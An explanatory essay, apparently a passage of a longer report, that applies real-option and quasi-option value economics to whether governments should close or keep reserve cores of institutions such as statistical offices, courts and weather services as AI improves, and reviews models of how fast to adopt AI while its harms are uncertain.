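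Legal powers can end on a fixed date, and only a legislature can restore them. Four years after Trade Adjustment Assistance closed to newly displaced workers, economists were still proposing that Congress bring back a version of it. Keeping an unused power in law costs almost nothing, so a government that repeals one to save money usually gives up more than it saves.

Public trust has no documented rebuild time, and it may not return at all. Karanicolas warns in The Regulatory Review that an agency that ignores its AI's failures until the press reports them could suffer a catastrophic loss of trust. A single court ruling against an enforcement action based on unreliable AI could cast doubt on years of other enforcement actions. Similarly, if households stop answering a statistical office's surveys, new staff and a larger budget may not persuade them to start again.

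### Applying the tests to six institutions

Suppose a government is considering closing each of the institutions below because it expects AI to do their work. The answers are rough judgements for a rich country. In every column after the second, a "yes" is a reason to keep the institution.

| Institution | Rebuild time and warning time | Needed with or without AI? | Does AI depend on it? | Would it work if the AI failed? | Cheap beside the loss? | What to keep |
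|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research funding agency | Several years to rebuild research teams; the harm appears slowly, so warning comes late | Partly, since experiments will still cost money | Yes, for new experimental results | Yes | The office is, the grants may not be | The office, and grants that train people |
| Statistical office | A few years for staff, never for missed data; almost no warning | Yes | Yes, for data and checking | Yes, if it runs its own surveys | Yes | The main data series, without a break |
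| Specialist medical training | About ten years, more if the teachers have left; perhaps a few years' warning | Until AI can treat patients safely without specialists | Yes, for checking | Yes, if doctors can still work without AI | Usually, though training is expensive | Most training places, reviewed by specialty |
| Weather observation | Years for equipment, never for missed readings; perhaps days of warning before a storm | Yes | Yes, for data | Yes, with a conventional forecasting model | Yes | The observations, whoever makes the forecasts |
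| Courts | Years to train judges and clear a backlog; weeks of warning | Yes | Yes, to settle disputes about its decisions | Yes, if hearings don't need the software | Yes | Judges, and the right to a hearing |
| Unemployment insurance | Months or years to pass laws and build payment systems; weeks of warning | Yes, especially if AI displaces workers | No | Mostly, though income falls as claims rise | Yes, since benefits cost little when few people claim | The law, the payment system and a reserve |

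The case for keeping statistical offices and weather observation is the clearest, because no later spending can recover data they failed to record. This is a stronger reason to keep the measurements going than to preserve the organisations that make them. A weather service could give up most of its forecasting if commercial forecasts proved better, as long as somebody kept reading the instruments and publishing the results.

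Unemployment insurance differs from the others because a government may need it most if AI succeeds. The scheme covers ordinary layoffs if AI comes late, but it can also start paying millions of office workers within weeks if AI comes early and replaces them, provided that its computers work and it has enough money. Payroll taxes usually fund such schemes, so mass layoffs reduce their income just as claims rise, which makes the reserve as important as the staff.

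Research funding is the hardest case. A funding agency could reasonably stop paying people to do mathematics that AI does better. It has more reason to keep funding a laboratory that trains experimental biologists, because a cut would take years to reverse and AI will need somebody to run the experiments it learns from. The agency would do better to decide grant by grant than to defend its whole budget as insurance.

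Any cuts to medical training should also be selective, because software may take over most scan reading long before it can manage a difficult birth. A health ministry that cut every specialty by the same percentage would keep too many radiologists or too few obstetricians.

### The case for letting institutions go

An institution kept as insurance costs money every year, and its staff may obstruct the technology that threatens their jobs. The institution may also become useless. In *AI and Leviathan* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023), Samuel Hammond, chief economist at a US think tank, describes how this could happen if government hardly changes while AI improves quickly.

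In Hammond's scenario, AI that matches people on most tasks becomes possible by 2029. Between 2032 and 2035, many federal responsibilities are "simply rendered obsolete". The road safety agency has lost its purpose because most cars drive themselves, and private sensors and commercial satellites have replaced what the National Weather Service offered. Life-saving drugs are stuck in the official approval process, so patients turn to grey markets. AI-assisted lawsuits overwhelm the courts and push more disputes into private arbitration, where an AI judge can decide a case in an afternoon. Judicial review, Senate procedure and union protests hold up civil service reform.

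Hammond's historical example is the taxi. Cities used to regulate their own taxis, and then Uber and Lyft offered passengers something better. In markets like New York, taxis' share of trips fell from about 90% to about 10% in five years. In another piece for the Foundation for American Innovation, he imagines an "Uber for governance", in which competing software platforms settle disputes and track reputations, work that the state does now.

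The Fogbank story also supports closure more than people usually notice. The $69 million overrun was about 2% of what the NNSA then expected the whole W76 programme to cost. If the old factory would have cost more than about $5 million a year to run, keeping it open for the roughly fifteen years until 2008 would have cost more than the overrun. The cost of building the new factory should be added to the overrun, but closure may still have been cheaper. The Navy could tolerate the delay because it still had the old warheads and could replace their ageing parts, whereas a city that had closed its courts would have no comparable backup.

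Later technology can also make rebuilding easier. In 2000 computer models were too crude to show that a substitute for Fogbank would work, but by 2007 they had improved enough for the NNSA to develop one. Los Alamos National Laboratory now has an AI tool, Terrier, that searches more than two million weapons documents. The team behind it calculated that one person would need about 2,000 years to catalogue the laboratory's eight decades of papers. If the necessary information was written down, someone restarting an old process today could find in minutes what a Fogbank engineer might have spent months looking for.

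The prospect of AI helping to rebuild an institution is a good reason to rely less on old staff to remember where things are. It's a weaker reason to close the institution, because the government would need to rebuild mainly in futures where AI had disappointed, and it could not then rely on the more advanced AI it had expected. Today's AI would still be available, and it could search archives, draft regulations and help train recruits. But it could not supply missing census answers, give a new doctor ten years of practice or persuade parliament to pass a law.

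### What a bureaucracy does that AI might not replace

Shortly after Donald Trump won a second term, someone close to DOGE, Elon Musk's project to cut the federal government, was asked whether firing large numbers of experts would harm national security. The person replied that it didn't matter, because artificial general intelligence would arrive in 2026 and the government would have to eliminate most of the jobs then anyway. This argument relied on a specific arrival date, left no time for adoption, and included no plan for a delay.

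The story comes from *AI as Social Technology*, by the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in May 2026. They argue that AI can't replace bureaucracy in the way such people expect. Large institutions process information by reducing a complicated world to summaries that people can act on, such as prices, census categories and unemployment rates. Every summary leaves something out. An AI model is also a kind of summary, so a government that replaces an agency with a model exchanges some blind spots for others.

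Farrell and Shalizi also say that agencies have to choose between goals that can't be compared on a common scale. The Work Projects Administration, a Depression-era US jobs programme, had to balance stimulating the economy against helping the unemployed immediately. Software that looks for the most efficient way to reach a stated goal can't calculate how much of one goal is worth giving up for another. Officials work out such compromises at every level, often by adjusting to colleagues in other offices without an order from the top.

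In a companion post on Programmable Mutter, *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE*, Farrell relates this to a disagreement about whom officials should answer to. If their job is only to carry out the leader's orders, an obedient machine could replace them. Reformers who want officials to respond to the public would give them more freedom to solve problems that their superiors haven't noticed.

Farrell and Shalizi also argue that a human official who meets an unusual case can use it to rethink what the rule means, while an algorithm may apply its old categories with misplaced confidence. They extend this argument to AI that nobody has invented yet, arguing that every statistical model gives up some accuracy on rare cases to do better on common ones.

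That now looks too sweeping, because the tools that helped with the Navier–Stokes problem were working on something nobody had solved before. Mathematicians can check a proof, but a benefits office may never find out that it misjudged an unusual claim. This is a good reason to keep people who check decisions and hear appeals, but it doesn't show that AI will judge unusual claims worse than a tired clerk would.

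The argument about conflicting goals is stronger, but it justifies keeping fewer jobs than it might seem to. Officials, like AI, have no common scale for comparing goals, but ministers, courts and voters can hold them to account for their choices. A capable AI might weigh the options just as well, so the essential thing is to keep someone the public can hold responsible. That could take far fewer people than the agency employs now.

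In Maoist China, provincial statistics exaggerated the harvests, the central authorities took crops based on those figures, and more than 30 million people starved. A clever AI reading the same reports might have noticed that the figures were implausible, but somebody would still have had to go to the villages and weigh the grain. Modern officials also have reasons to exaggerate their results, so a government that relies on AI to read its reports will need independent statisticians at least as much as before.

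Farrell and Shalizi accept that AI could make many bureaucratic processes more efficient and perhaps automate some completely. They expect it to be very good, for instance, at translating between the jargons of the armed services and at combining papers in a Nebraska field office with statistics held in Florida. They don't measure how well AI performs in any particular agency, so their argument isn't enough to decide whether a given office should close.

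Hammond's scenario can't settle the question either, and some of its examples are less convincing than they look. If most cars drive themselves, one software fault could affect every car of the same model at once, and somebody will need the power to recall them. The flood of lawsuits, a danger Hammond also discussed in an interview with Forethought, is a reason to give the courts more capacity. Hammond doesn't recommend the scenario, which ends with a warning that AI may harm us by "upending the very institutions we'll need" later.

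His account suggests a sensible order, in which an institution closes only after its replacement is in use. In his account, federal agencies become obsolete three to six years after human-level AI becomes possible, and passengers were already using Uber when the taxi trade shrank. In the essay on private governance, he wants the state to improve its core services before making room for private alternatives. A weather service could likewise compare commercial forecasts with its own through several storm seasons before dismissing any forecasters.

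## Putting a price on keeping a fallback

When a weather service keeps paying its forecasters after software has taken over their work, the money buys the public the chance to put them back in charge if the software performs worse than expected, even though the spending will look wasteful. Economists call this kind of fallback a *real option*, meaning the ability, but not the duty, to take a practical step later, such as reopening or expanding a service.

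The idea comes from the stock market. The buyer of a call option pays a small sum now for the right to buy a share at a fixed price later, and lets the right lapse if the share price falls. The economist Robert Pindyck applied this to firms in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990). A firm that builds a factory usually can't get its money back, but it can usually wait for news about prices and costs before it builds. Building uses up the option to wait, and Dixit and Pindyck count the lost option as part of the factory's cost in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994).

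Closing an agency is hard to undo, and a government can usually put it off. Closing it now therefore gives up the option to decide later, and a budget that records only the saved salaries leaves out that cost.

### The value of waiting to learn

Environmental economists worked this out before economists who study firms did. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, asked when a planner should develop wild land if development is irreversible and the value of the unspoilt land is still uncertain. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, asked the same about a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain benefits with average values take irreversible steps too often, even if they don't mind risk.

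*Quasi-option value* is the extra value of avoiding an irreversible step while information is still coming in. According to *Exploring cost-benefit analysis of research, development and innovation infrastructures* (2016), Arrow and Fisher accepted that the idea could apply outside environmental economics, because uncertainty, new information and irreversibility affect many other decisions. All three affect the decision to close an agency whose work AI may or may not be able to do.

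Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the calculation for two periods. With an agency in place of the wild land, it becomes:

Value of keeping the agency now = B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}]

Value of closing the agency now = B₁(1) + E[B₂(1, θ)]

B₁ is the net benefit in the first period and B₂ the net benefit in the second. 0 means the agency is open and 1 means it is closed. θ (theta) is what the government doesn't yet know, in this case whether AI can do the work. E is the average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and "max" means the larger of the two amounts that follow it. Only the first line has a "max", because only a government that still has its agency can choose again in the second period.

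A government that ignores the prospect of learning works out the average result of each course and then picks the better average. Quasi-option value is the difference between choosing after the news and choosing before it:

Quasi-option value = E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}] − max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}

This can be zero but never negative, because someone who chooses after seeing the outcome does, on average, at least as well as someone who must choose beforehand.

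An invented example, with no discounting, shows how much the difference can matter. A service costs $100 million a year. AI takes over the work now, but the government needs five years to find out whether AI is good enough. Closing the service now saves $500 million over those years. If AI then proves inadequate, the government pays $600 million to rebuild, and the public goes four years without a proper service, at a loss of $200 million a year. Failure after closure therefore costs $1.4 billion.

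Take the chance that AI suffices to be 63%, the figure that Kokotajlo's forecast gave for expert-level AI by January 2033. Keeping the whole service for the first five years is the baseline, with a value of zero. What the government does after that gives one of four results:

| After year five | AI suffices | AI fails |
|---|---|---|
| Service open for another five years | −500, for staff nobody needs | 0 |
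| Service closed | 0 | −1,400 |

A government that has kept the service and learned whether AI suffices can avoid any loss by closing the service if AI suffices and continuing it if AI fails. A government that had to commit today would expect to lose 315 by keeping the service open (63% of 500) or 518 by closing it in year five (37% of 1,400). It would keep the service open, so the quasi-option value is the 315 it would expect to lose.

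Closing now saves 500 and carries the same expected loss of 518, so it is worth −18. A planner who expects to learn values keeping the service at zero, and so keeps it. Henry described the mistake of forgetting about learning, which here lowers the value of keeping the service to −315 and leads the planner to close it. The mistake also lowers the threshold for closure from a 64% chance that AI suffices to 47%.

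Economists don't agree on how to measure the gain. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the OECD's guide to cost-benefit analysis, subtracts the better of the two immediate commitments from the value of waiting. In the example, the better commitment is to close the agency now, so the gain is 18 instead of 315. Fisher argued that the environmental measure was formally equivalent to the one Dixit and Pindyck use for firms. But his proof holds only if the planner would prefer to keep the agency even with no prospect of learning more, and here the planner would close it. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) had already distinguished the environmental measure from a related one in the literature on firms.

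In practice, the government should compare complete plans, including what it will do after it learns more, rather than add a separate sum for option value. The OECD similarly holds that the size of this value matters less than whether the chance to learn changes the decision.

### Why only the bad news counts

Ben Bernanke, who later chaired the US Federal Reserve, gave a simpler way to reach the same threshold. In the working paper *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980), he advises investors to commit themselves only if delay costs more than the probability that the commitment will prove a mistake, multiplied by the size of the mistake. In the example, delay costs 500, because the government goes on paying the staff. The size of the mistake is 1,400. If q is the chance that AI suffices, the government should close the service only when:

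500 > 1,400 × (1 − q)

That requires q to be above 64%. This threshold doesn't depend on how good AI might turn out to be. Bernanke (1983), the published version, calls this the "bad news principle", and Maoz (2004), in *More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"*, explains that it holds because people who waited also benefit from good news when it comes. If AI proves brilliant, a government that kept its service can close it in year five and have the same AI from then on, losing only the 500 it spent on waiting.

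The chance that AI may become astonishingly good therefore gives a minister no extra reason to close the service now. It would if keeping the service delayed the AI, for instance because staff obstructed it or their salaries used up the money for installing it. The minister would then have to show how long the delay was likely to be.

Some evidence suggests that people reason this way. *Investment under Uncertainty*, an experimental study by John List and Michael Haigh with the same title as Dixit and Pindyck's book, tested the theory on students and professional traders, and their decisions broadly fitted it. Ministers may behave differently, however, because traders risk their own bonuses, while a minister may have moved to another department before a decision turns out badly.

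Bernanke's main example is a country that imports energy from a new cartel. Investors can buy energy-intensive machines, which will earn the most if the cartel collapses, or energy-saving machines, which will earn the most if it lasts. Both earn something either way, but investors may buy neither while the cartel's future is in serious doubt. Raising all the possible profits can even stop investment if it widens the gap between the right machine and the wrong one. For the same reason, higher stakes from AI can be a reason to delay closing an agency.

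Bernanke also points out that uncertainty affects the decision only if it is likely to shrink soon. A ministry that keeps its old staff but never measures how well the AI does their work is paying for an option it won't know when to use.

### Closing, mothballing and reopening

So far we have assumed that the government can pay to reopen the service if AI fails. Sometimes reopening will cost too much, even when everybody agrees that closure was a mistake. Avinash Dixit's 1989 article on entry and exit decisions describes a firm that pays one lump sum to open and another to close, while the price of its product varies unpredictably. The firm opens only when the price is comfortably above its full costs, and closes only when the price has fallen well below its running costs. Between those two levels, the firm stays as it is, whether open or closed.

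Suppose AI does the work tolerably, but the old service would be worth 20 a year more than it costs. A government that still had the service would keep it. A government that had closed it would have to spend 600 to reopen it and wait thirty years to recover the money, so it would probably leave the service closed. The two governments have the same evidence about AI but act differently because of a decision one of them made years earlier.

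Dixit and Pindyck add a third state, in which the firm *mothballs* its plant. A shipowner can lay up a tanker when freight rates are low, pay a few people to look after it, and put it back to work when rates recover. Laying up the ship makes sense only if looking after it costs much less than sailing it and returning it to service costs much less than buying another.

For a public service, the equivalent is a *reserve core*, a reduced version of the institution that the government keeps so that it can expand it again. In the example, let a reserve core cost 15 a year. The government then saves 85 a year, or 425 over five years. If AI fails, restoring the service costs 150 and takes two years, during which the public loses 200 a year. Failure therefore costs 550 instead of 1,400. The three plans are now worth:

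- Keep everything: 0
- Keep the reserve core: 425 − 550 × (1 − q)
- Close: 500 − 1,400 × (1 − q)

Keeping the core beats keeping everything when 425 is more than 550 × (1 − q), which is true when q is above about 23%. Closing saves 75 more than keeping the core but costs 850 more if AI fails, so it beats the core only when 75 is more than 850 × (1 − q), which requires q above about 91%. The government should therefore keep everything if q is below about 23%, keep the core if q is between about 23% and 91%, and close the service if q is higher.

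A government that compares only closure with full retention will use the threshold of 64%. Between 23% and 64%, it will pay for a full staff when a core would have been enough, and between 64% and 91%, it will close a service that it should have kept in reduced form. At 64%, full retention and closure are both worth about zero, while the core is worth about 229. Much public argument about cutting agencies is between people who want to close them and people who want to leave them alone, so overlooking the option of a core could be expensive.

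| Chance that AI suffices | Keep everything | Keep the core | Close | Best plan | Highest yearly cost at which the core would still be best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | −15 | −620 | Keep everything | 12 |
| 63% | 0 | 221.5 | −18 | Keep the core | About 59 |
| 95% | 0 | 397.5 | 430 | Close | 8.5 |

The last column shows the most the government should pay each year to keep the core. If AI has a 63% chance of succeeding, that is about 59, nearly four times the core's actual cost of 15. At 95% it is only 8.5, so the core is poor value and the government should close the service. At 20% the core is slightly too expensive because AI will probably fail, and a full staff could then carry on without a gap.

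The 63% probability does not include time for adoption, and allowing four years for it lowers the probability to 28%. At 28%, closing the service is worth −508, while keeping a core is still worth 29. A minister who forgot the delay would therefore lose heavily by closing the service but not by keeping a core.

### What moves the thresholds

The thresholds depend on when money is spent and saved, how soon the evidence arrives, and how hard it is to rebuild the institution. In the table below, only the change listed in each row is applied.

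| Case | Keep everything below | Close above | Threshold if the core is left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 23% | 91% | 64% |
| Discounting at 5% a year | 8% | 89% | 55% |
| Reliable review after two years | 69% | 96% | 86% |
| Rebuilding after closure costs half as much | 23% | 86% | 55% |
| Rebuilding after closure costs half as much and takes half as long | 23% | 50% | 29% |

Discounting means treating later money as worth less than money now. The figures above use year-end payments and spread the rebuilding costs evenly over the rebuilding period. Discounting favours cuts, because the savings come in the first five years and the costs of failure begin in the sixth. It changes the upper threshold only slightly, but full retention becomes the best plan only if AI is very likely to fail. A ministry that uses a high discount rate also gives less weight to the people who would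 go without the service in year eight, which may be harder to defend than giving less weight to distant savings on office rent.

An early review favours keeping more. If the government can learn the answer in two years, full retention costs 200 instead of 500, while failure after closure still costs 1,400. Keeping everything then makes sense unless AI has at least a 69% chance of success. If the review took ten years, keeping only the core would save 850, more than the 550 that failure could cost, so full retention would never be the best plan.

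An early review has this effect only if it is reliable. Two years without a recession or an epidemic may provide little evidence of how AI would handle one. A service closed for only two years might also be cheaper to restore, because many of the old staff would still be available, and the lower cost would bring the thresholds down again.

Cheaper rebuilding favours closure. If AI tools that search old archives halved the cost of rebuilding from 600 to 300, the upper threshold would fall only from 91% to 86%. If they also halved the time from four years to two, the threshold would fall to 50%. Time matters so much because lost service accounts for 800 of the 1,400 cost of failure. A government that wants to make closure safer may therefore do better to shorten the training course or keep the legal powers in force than to set aside money for rebuilding.

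If the public in the example could wait without loss, much as the Navy did with its old warheads during the Fogbank delay, full retention would not be the best choice at any odds. Closing would then be better than keeping the core at odds above about 83%.

### When learning does not favour flexibility

Whether a government should keep more in reserve because it expects to learn more about AI depends on the decision it faces. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, showed the general result by comparing people who are equally uncertain today but will learn different amounts before their next decision.

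If the choice today is between an irreversible step and keeping every option open, the prospect of learning more always counts against the irreversible step. Epstein also considers a planner who can pave farmland for roads now or later but can't turn roads back into farmland. A planner who expects to learn more paves less now. Staff cuts that a ministry can extend but can't reverse resemble this case, so the result supports cutting in stages.

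Savings are different because expecting better information can lead someone to save either more or less. They have a reason to save more so that they can invest more when the information comes. But better information also makes each dollar saved more useful, so they can afford to spend more today. Which effect is stronger depends on how much the saver dislikes risk. In Epstein's model, people with low risk aversion save more when they expect to learn more, people with high risk aversion save less, and at one level in between, expecting to learn more makes no difference.

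A firm that has to order machines now but can hire workers later is in a similar position. If workers can easily do the machines' work, the prospect of learning more about future prices leads the firm to order fewer machines and adjust later by hiring more or fewer workers. If they can't, it may order more machines.

A government deciding how much money to hold against mass unemployment resembles the saver more than the planner with the farmland. If it expects to know within two years which workers AI has displaced, it can direct its help more accurately, so a smaller fund might be enough. But it might instead want a larger fund, because it will know how to use the money. The theory doesn't settle this in general, so an official who cites "option value" in support of a bigger reserve has to show that the second effect is stronger.

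Later work has narrowed the disagreement but not ended it. *Preferences Yielding the "Precautionary Effect"* (2009) concludes that only a restricted class of preferences leads to more caution whatever the new information is like. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, published by the research institute Resources for the Future, finds that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails for people who are very reluctant to shift consumption between periods. These limits matter less when an agency is closed completely, where Epstein's simplest result applies.

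A more practical objection is that people sometimes learn nothing by waiting. Charlier, in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, considers cases, such as the release of genetically modified organisms, in which only the irreversible step produces new information. The usual reason for holding back can then disappear. Bernanke also allows that learning by doing may give investors a reason to go ahead. *Exploring cost-benefit analysis of research, development and innovation infrastructures* finds that the information produced by building a research facility can have an effect similar to a taste for risk.

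Someone who wants to close an agency could use this argument. If staff quietly correct the AI's mistakes for five years, the government may learn only that AI and staff together can do the job. The worked example avoids this problem by giving the work to AI from the first day under all three plans. A real ministry would have to arrange this, perhaps by keeping the core staff away from ordinary cases. Economists use models of AI adoption to study the separate question of how quickly to hand over the work when the handover itself provides the evidence.

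### What the method cannot price

The method needs a value for q, and forecasters disagree about it. The OECD suggests that waiting can help even when nobody knows the probabilities, because it may reveal them, but the government has to choose a plan before then. Officials who won't name a probability can compare the same three plans by *regret*, the gap between what a plan yields in a given future and what the best plan for that future would have yielded.

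The figure for lost service is also hard to establish. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests, by Bulte and colleagues, in which quasi-option value (the value of waiting to learn more) justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, the value of waiting a year to learn more came to over 75% of what people would pay for the improvement. These results are too far apart for a planner to borrow a standard percentage for the value of waiting.

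Sometimes the best plan is the same across a wide range of estimates of the public's loss. At odds of 63%, the core remains the best choice for any loss from zero to about 499 a year. The choice between closing and full retention is much more sensitive to the estimate. It reverses if the loss falls from 200 to 187, and few ministries could measure a service's value that precisely.

Adding up the losses also hides who bears them. A loss of 200 a year might mean slightly slower permits for everybody or several thousand defendants waiting in jail for an interpreter. The calculation treats these as equal. It has no good way to handle permanent losses either, such as a missing year of employment data or a patient who died while a health service was training new doctors. Anyone who puts a price on those losses must first make a moral judgement.

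The example also assumes that the core will work when the government needs it. If the core had decayed so badly that the government had to start again, a failure of the AI would cost 1,400 on top of the 75 already spent on it. At odds of 63%, keeping the core is still the best plan if the core has at least about a 30% chance of working. At 85%, it would need about a 59% chance, because the AI is less likely to fail and the yearly payments are therefore harder to justify.

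Finally, the government in the example acts as soon as the evidence arrives in year five. Each year of delay would add another 200 to the cost of failure, with or without a core.

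## How fast to adopt AI while its effects are still being learned

A government can give AI a service's work in stages, starting with one office or the easiest cases and handing over more as its confidence grows. How fast it should go depends on whether it could take the work back and whether AI's faults would become apparent while it waited.

### If time reveals the danger

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) works out the best pace for a whole economy to adopt a new technology. In its model, every sector starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which the paper calls a disaster. Its examples include mass unemployment and disinformation that damages democracy. If a disaster happens, the sectors using the new technology suffer damage every year, and some of them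 can't switch back. Schools, for instance, might be unable to give up chatbots even after it became clear that chatbots harmed learning.

Nobody knows whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one lowers the chance that it is. In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, that chance starts at 20%, and a disaster that is coming takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without one, the chance that it is still to come has fallen to about 8%.

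A sector should switch when its gain this year exceeds the loss it risks. If the new technology suits every sector equally well, the condition is:

Qₙ − Qₒ > μλη × (Qₒ/(ρ − gₒ) + (δ − 1)Qₙ/(ρ − gₙ))

Qₒ and Qₙ are a sector's yearly output with the old and the new technology, and gₒ and gₙ are the rates at which those technologies improve. μ is the chance that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive (5% in the example), and η is the chance that the sector couldn't switch back (50%). δ is the yearly damage as a multiple of the new technology's output, and ρ is the discount rate. The long bracket is what a sector loses if it can't switch back, which is all the future output of the old technology plus the amount by which the damage exceeds the output of the new one.

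The gain from adopting AI grows as AI improves, and the risk shrinks as μ falls. Sectors where AI could do the least damage switch first. Each time μ halves, the planner can accept roughly twice as much excess damage. More sectors therefore switch after later halvings than after early ones, so adoption starts slowly and speeds up.

The example assumes damage of between one and five times a sector's output, a discount rate of 4%, and an old technology that improves by 2% a year. With these figures, the condition gives the following shares:

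| Years without a disaster | Chance that one is still coming | Sectors using AI, if it improves by 2.6% a year | Sectors using AI, if it improves by 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | None | Under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | All | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | All | All |

Full adoption takes about 40 years with the slower AI and almost 60 with the faster. The faster AI is worth trying sooner, but after about year 22 it should spread more slowly, because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that damage grows in proportion to AI's capabilities, as when software that writes better reports can also write more convincing lies. Faster growth also gives the future more weight relative to the present, so a permanent mistake matters far more than a short delay. A permanent yearly harm counts as much as 71 years of that harm at today's level with the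 slower AI, and as much as 500 years with the faster.

The result reverses when the damage would be smaller than the output. A council that uses AI to transcribe its meetings should adopt it sooner if it improves faster, because the worst it can expect is errors in the minutes. But if officials think there is even a modest chance of large damage, they have a reason to wait longer.

The figures of 40 and 60 years depend too much on the model's assumptions to serve as a timetable. If a coming disaster took two years on average to arrive instead of 20, the same calculation would give about 12 years for the slower AI. The calculation also works only if AI improves at a rate below the discount rate, so it can't describe an economy in which AI had made growth ten times faster.

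### If only use reveals the danger

The economist Joshua Gans objects that officials often can't discover a technology's harms until people use it. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) models a government that chooses how much AI to adopt in each of two periods. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted it, so a government that adopts no AI in that period learns nothing about whether it is harmful.

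Suppose AI brings benefits worth 100 a period, with a 40% chance that it also does damage worth 300. Its expected value in the first period is −20, so a government that couldn't learn from experience would not adopt it. But if the government adopts AI everywhere for one period, it learns for certain whether AI is harmful. It then drops AI if it is harmful and keeps it if it isn't, which is worth 60 on average in the second period. The expected value over both periods is 40, so the government should adopt AI at full speed, because a smaller trial might miss the harm.

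This works only if the government can stop. If it couldn't, full adoption would be worth −40 over the two periods, and at these odds partial adoption would be a net loss too. If the chance of harm were 35%, the best plan would be to adopt AI in a little under half of the economy, which would give a fair chance of noticing the harm without leaving everybody stuck with it.

Gans compares each case with a government that expects to learn nothing:

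| How harm comes to light | If adoption can be reversed | If it can't |
|---|---|---|
| With time | Same speed | Slower if the government expects a net benefit, otherwise the same |
| Through use | Faster | Slower if the government expects a net benefit, sometimes faster if it expects net harm |

The disagreement is therefore about where the evidence comes from. Acemoglu and Lensman think people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread, though they accept that early adoption might teach more. Gans replies that laboratory tests suit medicines and building materials better than technologies that change how people behave. A new social media algorithm might look harmless in a short test but change its users' habits over several years.

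Each side seems right about some faults. A tax office can use old returns to test whether software spots false claims, but it has to start relying on the software to find out whether taxpayers will learn to fool it.

Learning about AI's effects may not require relying on it everywhere. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) assume that the first few testers reveal more than the last few. If the chance of getting an answer rose with the square root of the number of testers, a quarter of the full sample would give an even chance. In their model, a regulator should either allow immediate release or require a limited trial and use its results to decide between wider release and withdrawal. They cite Anthropic, which restricted access to its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 while the company learned about the risks.

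This weakens Gans's case for adopting AI at full speed, but a small trial can miss harms that come from scale, such as an office coping badly once its experienced staff have left.

Organisations also have a commercial reason to start small. *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, a 2026 model of AI adoption by firms, shows that expecting better AI next year can make full deployment less attractive this year, especially when the parts of a system are hard to replace. A pilot can teach staff skills that carry over to the next system. Full deployment may still be better if the firm would learn much more from it than from a pilot.

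### How a fallback can justify going faster

In Acemoglu and Lensman's condition, a fallback lowers η, the chance that a sector can't switch back. A fallback that lowered η from 50% to 10% would cut the time to full adoption from 43 years to about 22 for the slower AI, and from 59 years to about 34 for the faster AI.

The effect is just as large in the example based on Gans's model. At a 40% chance of harm, a government that can't reverse its decision should avoid AI, a choice worth zero, while one that can reverse it should adopt AI everywhere, a choice worth 40. It would therefore make sense to spend up to 40 on a fallback that made the decision reversible. People who want public services to adopt AI quickly have a reason to support that spending, even if they expect never to need the old service again.

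However, both models assume that the fallback stops the harm at once. A benefits office that brings back its caseworkers can correct future decisions, but it can't restore a home that a family lost because of an earlier one. If the caseworkers need four years to return, the decision to adopt AI is only partly reversible, and the case for adopting it quickly is weaker.

Gans also considers spending that reduces the harm from AI, such as social security for people who lose their jobs, or better cybersecurity. If such spending cut the damage from 300 to 200, AI would be worth adopting at a 40% chance of harm even if nobody expected to learn anything from doing so. The government would then have a stronger case for using AI, but less reason to adopt it early just to learn about its effects.

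### The option argument against early AI laws

In *The Value of Waiting*, Will Rinehart (2025) of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that regulators who hold their powers in reserve have a real option. They can act later, when they know which problems are real, whereas an early law may regulate the wrong thing. This is the same reasoning as quasi-option value, applied to passing a statute instead of closing an agency.

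Rinehart denies that waiting leaves the public unprotected. The federal government already has more than 500 regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI, and powers over consumer protection and product recalls. Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, partly supports this view, finding that rules that apply after harm occurs, particularly liability, often work better than restrictions in advance.

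Waiting to regulate keeps choices open when a harm appears early, someone can stop it, and the victims can recover. If an online shop's AI overcharges customers, they will complain, and the shop can refund them under existing laws. A statute on AI pricing would add little and might be out of date within a year.

But waiting can close off choices, because firms and schools keep adopting AI in the meantime. If legislators take five years to decide how far schools may depend on it, the schools may already have decided for themselves. Acemoglu and Lensman argue that firms also tend to adopt AI too fast because they bear only part of the damage. The two economists suggest keeping AI out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen and letting other sectors choose freely. In their model, some rule of this kind always does better than no rule. It restricts firms today but preserves the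 most important later choice, whether to let AI into those sectors.

Rinehart answers people who fear an existential catastrophe by arguing that detection matters more than prevention. This is the weakest part of his argument, because detecting a harm is of little use if nobody can undo it. Someone also has to do the detecting. A law requiring AI companies to report serious incidents would produce the information he wants to wait for, so by his own reasoning it may be worth passing early.

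Some tools also take years to build, so a government that wants them in reserve has to start early. In 2026, as thezvi reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on the means of deliberately pacing automated AI development, but did not yet ask it to slow anything down. Building the capacity to regulate similarly gives a government the option to regulate later.

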